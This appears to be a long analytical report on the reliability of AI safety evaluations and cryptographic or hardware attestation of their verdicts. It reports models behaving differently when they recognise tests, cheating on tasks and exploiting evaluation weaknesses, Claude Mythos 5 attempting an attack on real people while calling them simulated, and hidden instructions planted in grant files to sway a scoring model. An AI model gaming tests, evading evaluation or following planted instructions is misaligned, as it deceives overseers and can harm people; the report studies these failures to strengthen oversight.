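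The strongest models were quite consistent across repeated runs of the same question. The published scores imply that four runs of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the same question would mix right and wrong answers only 0.4% of the time. The figure is 3.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 6.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models.

Small changes to a question often affected whether a model answered it correctly. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors, depending on the model, had errors on only one of their four questions. The model always got the other three right.

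If a model makes similar errors when it serves as a judge, taking the majority verdict from several runs will correct occasional slips but not the mistakes it makes every time. A laboratory that checks its judge on only one wording of each case may also miss failures that a slightly different wording would reveal. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for consistent answers fell from 92% to 74% at low reasoning effort, so an error rate measured at one setting may not hold at another.

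These results don't give an error rate for safety judges. The questions test elementary skills such as counting objects, and Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, which isn't a problem for a judge that reads only text. The 86% figure also requires 16 correct answers, so it can't be compared with a judge's accuracy on a single answer. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly without a calculator or other tools.

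*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared safety judges with themselves and with each other on six safety criteria, and concluded that they are limited in identifying potentially unsafe content. The study used no human labels, so it can show that a verdict is unstable but not which version is right.

### Mistakes that different models share

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two judges that each miss 13% of unsafe answers will both miss only 1.7% of them if their errors are independent, but still 13% if they miss the same answers.

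Kelly and colleagues found that different models often failed the same questions. In families where at least three models each failed at least one of the four questions, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model had failed on a question at random. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while few failed the other three. If judges shared a blind spot that widely, a majority vote on a pass-or-fail verdict would be wrong.

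Judges can also disagree so often that a majority vote is weak evidence that a label is right. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open models, with 4 billion, 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, to label about 280,000 responses from fifteen benchmarks, and used the majority label for its main results. All three models gave the same label only about 22% of the time, and any two agreed about 36% to 53% of the time. Three judges who flipped coins to choose between two labels would be unanimous 25% of the time. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks use different scoring rules, and stronger judges might agree more often.

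Disagreements between automated evaluators can be found without human labels. Shared errors are harder to measure because the evaluators agree, so finding them takes an independent source of correct answers. Studies of safety judges mostly report overall agreement, which doesn't show how often two judges miss the same unsafe answer.

People may be a better check on a model than another model is, because people and models find different things difficult. Kelly and colleagues found that human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64) across 19 categories of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. The human and model figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, all written to make models fail, so the correlation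 may not hold for safety judgements.

### Fixed graders

Automated evaluators that aren't language models can also make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Experienced engineers screened the problems in 2024. A model receives a description of a fault and changes the code, and ordinary software tests check whether the change is correct. These tests involve no learning or random choice of words.

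OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems. They were ones that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description didn't require. One test accepted only code containing a function with a particular name, which the description never mentioned.
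- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure means that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty. It is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the problems that were hard for models.

OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these faults have the opposite effect, because the tests check too little and let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers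 considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Rerunning such a test normally gives the same result, so consistent results are not evidence that the test is right. Which error matters depends on the claim in the attestation. A test that accepts bad solutions can wrongly support a claim that a model can do useful work reliably. A test that rejects correct solutions will underestimate the model, which may cause a false pass when the claim is that the model is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability.

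### When the system recognises a test

A language model, unlike a hashed message, can respond to signs that it is being tested, so it may behave differently in an evaluation than in use.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. It published new evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation.

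A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic says that this awareness makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Its own audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to detect cases where awareness affected what the model did. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each transcript, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. This was the result in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These percentages also depend on an automated judge, so any errors it makes affect them.

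*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the 43% figure doesn't show how the choices changed. A model might behave better, worse or just differently in a test, and Anthropic offers little estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 didn't always put such awareness into words, so the model's written reasoning could not be relied on to detect it.

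A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), reports how often models cheated on a task on which they were known to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It used one artificial task, and the model may have suspected a test even without the sentence, so the difference between 34% and 7% doesn't measure the gap between testing and real use.

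According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR, another independent evaluator, named evaluation awareness as its main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's alignment assessment of that model.

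Evaluators can also wrongly excuse unsafe behaviour because a model seemed to believe it was being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the test while stating that those people were simulated. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) notes that some models claim to be in a simulation even in real use. It recommends that evaluators still count harmful behaviour as important evidence when the model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real.

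A longer test doesn't remove this kind of error. Another thousand questions would give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, but wouldn't show how much its behaviour differs elsewhere.

### Errors that grow with optimisation

Scores can also become less accurate as developers improve their systems. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified problems, so the models must have seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included knowledge of a later software release that revealed what the hidden tests required. Such exposure need not be deliberate, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected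 exposure to the benchmark, but did not estimate how many points that exposure added.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and 70% are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little could explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or earlier exposure could explain others.

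UK AISI found a more direct form of the problem in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear capable of a difficult task when it has really exploited a weakness in the task or its surroundings. The score then partly measures the model's skill at finding such weaknesses, and that skill may improve as models become more capable.

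These cases show that the error exists, but not how fast it grows. To measure the growth, researchers would have to record an evaluator's miss rate, let developers train or select systems for high scores from that evaluator, and then have people check a new sample. The human-labelled studies of safety judges measured miss rates only once. Their rates of 1% to 13% may therefore be too low for a developer that uses the same judge to choose among many versions of a system, which would add to the advantage it already gains from repeated submissions.

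## Does proof that the evaluator ran as stated make its verdict trustworthy?

Proof that the evaluator ran as stated does not make its verdict trustworthy. An evaluator that misses 13% of harmful answers still misses them when someone proves that it ran correctly. The proof lets a relying party confirm that the evaluator E gave the system x the verdict v, without having to trust the signer. Two technologies can provide such proof. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, can sign a report of which code it ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check the result of a computation without seeing its secret inputs.

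### Running the evaluation in secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for cases where the developer won't hand over its model's weights, the auditor won't reveal its tests, and neither trusts the company whose computers run the evaluation. Everything secret goes into an enclave, the name for a trusted execution environment on the Amazon hardware they used:

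1. The enclave starts from a published software image. The hardware hashes the firmware and the image as they load, and engineers call the resulting hashes measurements.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs the public key together with the measurements, using a signing key designed never to leave the chip.
3. The developer and the auditor check that signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compare the measurements with those of an image they trust. The developer then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test code and data.
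4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test code on the model in a sandbox, which stops it from interfering with the rest of the enclave. This produces one overall result.
5. The enclave hashes the model, and hashes the test code and data together. The hardware signs the hashes, and the enclave publishes the signed report and the result in a public log.

Schnabl and colleagues write that the signed report ties the result to the hashes, but in their pseudocode the hardware signs only the hashes, and the enclave publishes the result separately. If someone implemented the pseudocode literally, an attacker could change "fail" to "pass" and the signature would still be valid. Including the result in the signed data fixes this.

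The same method can show users that they are talking to the tested model. A second enclave fetches the earlier report from the log, hashes the model the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the report. Each answer then comes with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

An optional first step compresses the model inside an enclave, because the secure hardware may have too little memory for the original. A signed report links the hashes of the two versions, and Schnabl and colleagues would let the developer deploy the original based on the compressed version's result. The report proves that the compressed model was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

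They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. XSum consists of documents to summarize, MMLU of multiple-choice questions, and ToxicChat of users' messages, a few of which try to provoke toxic answers. They also ran the compressed model on similar processors without an enclave, and an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor (GPU).

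| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | US$5.80 | US$2.61 | US$0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

According to the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but in the same table that figure is for the ordinary processor. The enclave's cost may still be acceptable for an evaluation that runs once. If Heron-2 were the size of this Llama model and wrote 150 tokens per answer, its 2,000 answers would take about 45 hours in the enclave and cost about US$17, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in secure hardware to reduce the overhead to about five times.

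A small neural network running in the enclave flagged 12 of 500 ToxicChat answers as toxic. The signed report would be just as valid if 40 were actually toxic.

### Grant applications and agents' actions

Two designs from 2026 apply the same idea to other kinds of verdict. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency applied its declared rules.

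For each application, the secure hardware would sign a bundle containing hashes of the original file and the cleaned-up text that the model read, the measurements of the model and rules, a timestamp and the scores. The agency would publish the approved measurements in advance, so it couldn't quietly change its rules afterwards. An appeals board could then check that the approved model had read the right text.

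The cleaning step exists because applicants may hide instructions to the model in their files, for example in white text on a white background. Bicakci acknowledges that no filter can anticipate every hiding place. If such an instruction got through and raised the score, the bundle would still be valid, since the approved model did process that text. Safety evaluations have a similar weakness when a language model judges the answers, because the system under test writes what the judge reads. Bicakci says that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision" and that a badly trained model would produce "attestable but poor evaluations".

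*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from signed logs of what an AI agent did and who authorised it. The operator's software writes those logs, so "the witness is also the suspect". Sokolov proposes using a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that records measurements of the software on a machine. The chip signs these measurements together with a hash of the agent's outcome and a fresh random number chosen by the verifier.

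In Sokolov's four test cases, the verifier accepted a correct report and detected a changed model measurement, an old report presented as new, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. The chip was emulated in software and a made-up digest stood in for the model, so the experiment shows that the protocol works as designed but does not show that any real hardware is secure.

### Trusting the chip

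A hardware report is itself a signed message, so a relying party depends on the vendor's keys and on the chip's isolation. Researchers have broken that isolation. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, use the host machine to interrupt the protected program at harmful moments, or make two memory addresses refer to the same location.

An attack that only reads memory exposes the weights and the test prompts, but one that changes what the program does, or extracts a signing key, can produce a valid report of an evaluation that never happened. Tsyrulnikov concedes that a hardware flaw would break every guarantee of the receipts described earlier, and the format has no way to revoke a compromised platform. The format also does not specify how the key that signs a receipt relates to the secure hardware. A verifier has to establish that separately,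 because otherwise the receipt could have come from any computer.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware. An attacker would then have to break every vendor's hardware to deceive someone who requires all the reports. But each additional vendor makes the audit's secrets less safe, because breaking one enclave is enough to leak them.

A large quantum computer would be a more general threat. In April, Valsorda (2026) wrote in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that none of the keys or root certificates behind such hardware were post-quantum (designed to withstand quantum computers). Valsorda had heard of no progress in replacing them, and new hardware takes years to reach users. Google researchers had just sharply reduced their estimate of the resources a quantum computer would need to break 256-bit elliptic curves,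 and two of the company's security experts had set 2029 as their deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Valsorda concluded that hardware attestation "can't be relied upon" and planned to treat it as barely an extra layer of defence. The weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 could cause the same problem sooner if they affect the signatures these chips use.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

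A zero-knowledge proof works without the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. Later it publishes an answer to a prompt and a proof that the committed model gave that answer. In principle, the same method can prove the result of a whole evaluation.

Such proofs are possible because checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector, say (2, 3), and multiplies the second matrix by it to get (28, 38). Multiplying the first matrix by (28, 38) gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by (2, 3) also gives (104, 236), so the claim passes.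 If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239 instead of 236, and the claim would have failed.

For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, this check takes less than a thousandth of the multiplications needed to compute the product in the standard way. Practical systems use a more elaborate method, the sumcheck protocol, which works even if the verifier has only the commitment to the weights.

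The verifier's numbers have to be unpredictable. A prover who knew the numbers would be 2 and 3 could claim a second row of (46, 48), which is wrong but also gives 236. A proof that anyone can check later usually gets its numbers from a hash, by the Fiat–Shamir method. The security proof for this method treats the hash function as a random oracle. The 2025 attack showed that this assumption can fail when the prover designs the computation.

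*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates that, for one such system, the chance of a false claim surviving any one round of the protocol is at most about 2^-103 in the random oracle model. An attacker who computed 2^60 hashes could therefore get a false proof accepted with probability up to roughly 2^-43. This is negligible, but because the bound assumes a random oracle, an attestation backed by such a proof may depend on random oracles twice, once for the signature and once for the proof.

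### How large a model can a proof cover?

The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. A 2024 system called zkLLM handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove a single run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the proofs too computationally demanding to use on models with tens of billions of parameters.

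That was out of date by November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which has proved that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 401 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

| System | Largest model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
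| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, 16 billion active | 71 to 93 times as long as reading the same text | Yes |

The FlashProve range comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 70 to 95 times. FlashProve's baseline is a server that only reads text. Reading is faster per token than writing, so the last two rows aren't directly comparable.

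Proving only part of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a sample of a model's layers and applies them to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, though in only one run. The sample may miss cheating that affects only a few layers.

Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model. If Heron-2 were that size and each of its 2,000 requests used that many tokens, the proofs would cost about US$130 and take 51 hours on one GPU. They would fill about 280 gigabytes, and a verifier would need nearly 11 hours to check them on one processor core. The laboratory would also have to prove the judge model's 2,000 verdicts, because the first set of proofs would cover only what Heron-2 wrote. The total would be affordable for a one-off evaluation, but proving every answer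 a popular service gives would multiply the service's computing costs many times.

Sable's proofs are meant for models whose weights are already public. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model.

FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about an answer, as Solberg points out. It handles windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof shows only that one token was the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. It also doesn't detect when a reply has been cut short, so a developer could cut off an answer in a safety test just before the harmful part.

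### Does the proof cover the model in use?

These proofs work with whole numbers, but companies usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the original model with a whole-number version that behaves a little differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

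Small differences of this kind may not matter much on average. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, Sable's versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But those tests don't measure whether both versions refuse the same dangerous requests. If a laboratory proves that it ran its evaluation on the whole-number version and the developer deploys the original, the attestation strictly describes a different system from the one deployed.

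Song objects to whole-number replacements for this reason and proposes checking the floating-point computation itself. The provider runs its model as usual and commits to the intermediate results. A proof then shows that randomly chosen steps are correct to within normal rounding error.

The check tolerates some cheating to reduce the work of proving. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. The check can still catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, which is its main purpose. It is less useful for safety tests, because the harmful part of an answer may be well under half of it. Song explicitly leaves small changes to the output out of scope. The tolerance can be lowered from 50% to 10%, but proving then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

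### Why an honest rerun can give a different result

If evaluations were exactly repeatable, a relying party with access to the model and the tests could run the evaluation again and compare digests, without needing secure hardware or proofs. Two features of language models usually prevent exact repetition.

One is sampling, the partly random choice of words. Recording the random seed helps, but Sokolov notes that this is enough only if the random number generator is reset each time and always uses the same algorithm.

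The other is the order of floating-point operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A GPU adds up thousands of products at once, and their order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is processing. As Solberg explains, this can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and with it the rest of the output.

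In Attestable Audits, Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three processor set-ups, and it answered 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% of the MMLU questions correctly. They attribute the differences to sampling, although their listed settings include a fixed seed.

An independent check therefore has to compare statistics, and these may be too imprecise to expose a false record. Suppose the laboratory signed a record that Heron-2 gave 4 harmful answers, and a second laboratory finds 9. If harmful answers occur at random at the same rate in both runs, a total of 13 will split at least this unevenly between two honestly recorded runs about 27% of the time. The second laboratory's count of 9 is therefore no evidence of fraud, though a count of 40 would be.

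A whole-number model like Sable's gives the same answer on any machine for a given prompt and seed, which solves this problem. But repeating the run still requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and Song points out that customers of a closed model never have all three. For them, a hardware report or a proof may be the only evidence of what happened, and it covers only one run, which may have been lucky.

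### When the check depends on an outside judgement

A proof can cover an automated judge because the judge is a computation. Some evaluations instead depend on a person's opinion or a laboratory experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether zero-knowledge proofs can cover these as well.

One of their examples is an AI system that reaches a "fit to work" verdict from an employee's medical records. Checking the verdict requires a physician to judge those records, which the employer shouldn't see. They call such an outside judgement an oracle f, a function that the parties can query but not compute. The prover claims to know a secret w, such as the medical records, that a public checking procedure accepts after querying f.

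Their first theorem is that no method works for every such check. When f is a random oracle, there is a check for which every sound protocol lets the verifier learn the secret. This holds even if the verifier is allowed to run much longer than the check. It also holds for debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a verifier.

The proof uses a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row corresponds to one possible secret, and the prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros. With m = 3, there are eight rows of three bits, and anyone can look through them. With m = 100, there are 2^100 rows and on average one contains only zeros, so nobody can find it by searching. Someone who knows which row it is can confirm it by reading 100 bits.

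Suppose that the table has no such row, which happens about 37% of the time. A cheating prover picks any row, pretends that it is all zeros and otherwise follows the protocol. The real table and the pretended one differ only in that row. If the verifier never looks at the row, it sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true, and it accepts. A verifier that reliably rejects false claims must therefore look at the row, and to do so it has to know the secret, which is the row's position in the table.

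Chiesa and colleagues compare the table to drug testing, where a row is a molecule, a column is a laboratory test, and a zero is a pass. A buyer who wants to confirm the results has to submit the molecule for testing, which reveals its structure. The same could happen if human raters judged a model's confidential answers, because a relying party could consult the raters only by showing them the answers. But real judgements aren't tables of independent random bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a private method for some particular kind of judgement.

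Their second theorem gives a way out. Suppose f signs every answer together with the question. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, every such check then has a zero-knowledge protocol that is efficient for the prover and quick to verify. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the check and keeps a record of each question q, answer a and signature on the pair (q, a).
2. It keeps the record secret and proves in zero knowledge that it has one in which the check accepts and every signature is valid.
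3. The verifier checks this proof with f's public key and never has to put a question to f.

This works because the remaining statement is about an ordinary computation on signatures. To prove a false claim, the prover would need a signature on an answer that f never gave, which unforgeability rules out. The theorem's protocol is interactive and needs no random oracle, though a faster, single-message version would usually need one.

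The verifier now depends on whoever signs f's answers. That could be secure hardware if f is a database or a model, the physician if f is a medical opinion, or the laboratory that ran the tests. Chiesa and colleagues say that this party sees the questions and "is trusted to sign only genuine answers" and to keep its key private. A genuine answer is the one f gave, even if it is wrong, so if the physician is mistaken, the protocol proves the mistaken conclusion as convincingly as it would a correct one.

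The theorem also treats f as a fixed function, whereas people and language models may answer the same question differently at different times. A prover could ask repeatedly and keep the signed answer it likes best. If a judge misses a harmful answer 13% of the time, independently on each try, ten tries have a 75% chance of producing at least one signed "harmless" verdict. To prevent this, the signer would have to remember earlier questions and repeat its first answer to each.

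### What each tool does to the error bound

The earlier bound on the probability that an unsafe system has a valid "pass" was the sum of five terms, and each tool reduces at most two of them.

| Term | Evaluation in secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof of the evaluation | Signed outside judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Not reduced, and the vendor's keys become another target | Not reduced, and false proofs become another risk | Not reduced |
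| Collision | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced |
| Wrong system | Reduced if the same hardware also serves the model | Reduced if the provider also proves its later answers | Not reduced |
| False pass (β) | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced |
| Dishonest or compromised signer | Reduced, but the vendor must be honest and the chip secure | Reduced | Reduced for whoever reports the result, but not for the judge |

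Secure hardware can help keep β from rising by hiding the test prompts from developers who might otherwise train on them. It can't lower β, because the enclave runs the same evaluator with the same blind spots.

In the earlier illustration, a 5% chance of a dishonest or compromised signer brought the limit to 11%. If perfect proofs removed that term and the 1% for the wrong system, the limit would be 5%, almost all of it from β. That limit applies to a single submission, but a developer whose unsafe system passes only on the fiftieth attempt can still attach a perfect proof to that pass.

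## What assumption about an evaluator could be defended?

A testing laboratory could defend the limited claim that its evaluator gives a false pass with probability at most β on unsafe systems drawn from a described population P, with at most k submissions. The random-oracle assumption doesn't carry over to evaluators, because a safety verdict has a correct value. But cryptographers' reasons for trusting ordinary assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, are a useful guide.

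### What makes an assumption respectable

Naor's 2003 paper *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* argued that cryptographers should judge an assumption by how easily someone could show that it is false. The assumption must first give exact figures for the size of the problem and the attacker's time and chance of success. Ideally, anyone can then publish a short puzzle that is solvable if the assumption is false, and anyone can check a solution. Factoring comes close to this ideal. A challenger publishes a product of two primes, like 3233 = 61 × 53 but much longer, and whoever finds the factors proves it by multiplying them.

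Such a challenge is harder to set for the claim that a signature scheme is unforgeable. The forger picks each message after seeing earlier signatures, so no fixed puzzle covers every attack. A referee would have to run the forger's program against a working signer. Naor calls this claim only "somewhat falsifiable". A reduction is valuable partly because it bases a claim like this on an assumption that is easy to test.

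Naor's classification leaves out another major reason for trusting an assumption, which is a history of failed attempts to break it. The competition that chose the hash function SHA-3 created such a history in public. *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012) describes how NIST ran the competition after researchers had found weaknesses in SHA-1. NIST published draft criteria for comment and received 64 entries in October 2008. It narrowed the field to 51, then 14, then 5, and chose Keccak in October 2012. Cryptographers published attacks on the candidates throughout, and the designers of two finalists, Grøstl and Skein, made significant changes in response.

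No published attack threatened the practical security of any finalist, so NIST compared how many rounds of each function attackers could break. A round is a scrambling step that the function repeats many times. BLAKE and Keccak had very large safety margins, while Grøstl and JH had the smallest. NIST also considered how much analysis each finalist had received. JH had received relatively little, which made the absence of a serious attack less reassuring.

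An evaluator could go through a similar process. Its designers would fix a version, define "unsafe" exactly and invite outsiders to find false passes. Testers could plant increasingly subtle faults and record where the evaluator starts to miss them, much as cryptographers attack more and more rounds. Checking a claimed success would be difficult. Anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying, but experts often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so a challenge would need a panel of people to label each system before the evaluator judges it.

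### A claim that tests can support

Heron-2's laboratory can't promise a small β for every model that is unsafe by its 0.5% standard, because a model just over the limit will pass more often than not. The table shows the chance that a model gives at most 10 harmful answers in 2,000, and therefore passes, if the judge makes no mistakes.

| Share of answers that would be harmful | Average number in 2,000 | Chance of passing |
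|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 58% |
| 0.85% | 17 | 5% |
| 1% | 20 | 1% |
| 2% | 40 | Less than 1 in 10 million |

The laboratory therefore has to leave a gap in its claim. For example, it could cover only models with a harmful share of at least 2% and promise nothing about those between 0.5% and 2%. At 2% or more, an unlucky choice of requests almost never causes a false pass. The remaining false passes come from kinds of harm the judge misses or from models that behave better when they recognise a test, and the laboratory can estimate how often these occur only by testing the evaluator on unsafe systems.

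Suppose the laboratory draws n systems from P that people have already found to be unsafe, and the evaluator fails them all. If the false-pass rate is β, this happens with probability (1 − β)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives β ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this old statistical rule to AI tests and calculates that 299 trials are enough for a limit of 1%. So if the evaluator failed all of 300 unsafe systems, the laboratory could claim with 95% confidence that β is at most 1%, because an evaluator with a higher false-pass rate would fail all 300 less than 5% of the time.

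To support a limit of 2^-128 in the same way, the laboratory would need about 3 × 2^128 unsafe systems, or roughly 10^39. Cryptographers derive such figures from a reduction and from the computation needed for the best known attack on the underlying problem, never from sampling. No comparable reduction exists for a language-model judge.

A trial here means a test of a whole system, so sending 2,000 prompts to one model counts as a single trial. Collecting 300 unsafe systems is expensive, but a laboratory can make some deliberately, for example by retraining models to comply with dangerous requests. Kaur calls a model known to have the dangerous property a positive control, and writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

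Closely related systems provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the laboratory makes its 300 systems from 12 base models, 25 from each, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 300 systems then count as about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

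False passes also increase the number of trials needed to support the claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of software that learns to control machines, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For a limit of 1% with 95% confidence, the numbers are 299, 473 and 628.

These figures assume that the laboratory fixes the number of trials in advance. If it recalculates the limit after every trial and stops when it likes the result, the 95% no longer holds. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this problem with a method based on betting. In the simplest version, an imaginary gambler bets that the false-pass rate is below 1%:

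1. The gambler starts with one dollar and risks a fraction λ of their money on each trial.
2. If the evaluator catches the unsafe system, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + 0.01λ. If it gives a false pass, the money is multiplied by 1 − 0.99λ.
3. If the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars, the laboratory rules out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

If the true rate is at least 1%, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. With λ = 1, the gambler reaches 20 dollars after 302 trials without a false pass, but loses 99% of the money on a single false pass. Setting λ = 0.5 reduces that loss to about half the money but raises the number of trials needed to 601.

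Li and colleagues combine many values of λ and apply the idea to a harder problem, the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was tighter than a standard one that doesn't even account for repeated checking. They also extend the method to tests in which an imperfect automated judge replaces some human labels.

Outsiders could also test the claim about β by drawing another 300 unsafe systems from P and seeing how many pass. If β is 1%, about three should pass, and seven or more would pass only about 3% of the time. Seven passes would therefore be good evidence that the laboratory's claim is false.

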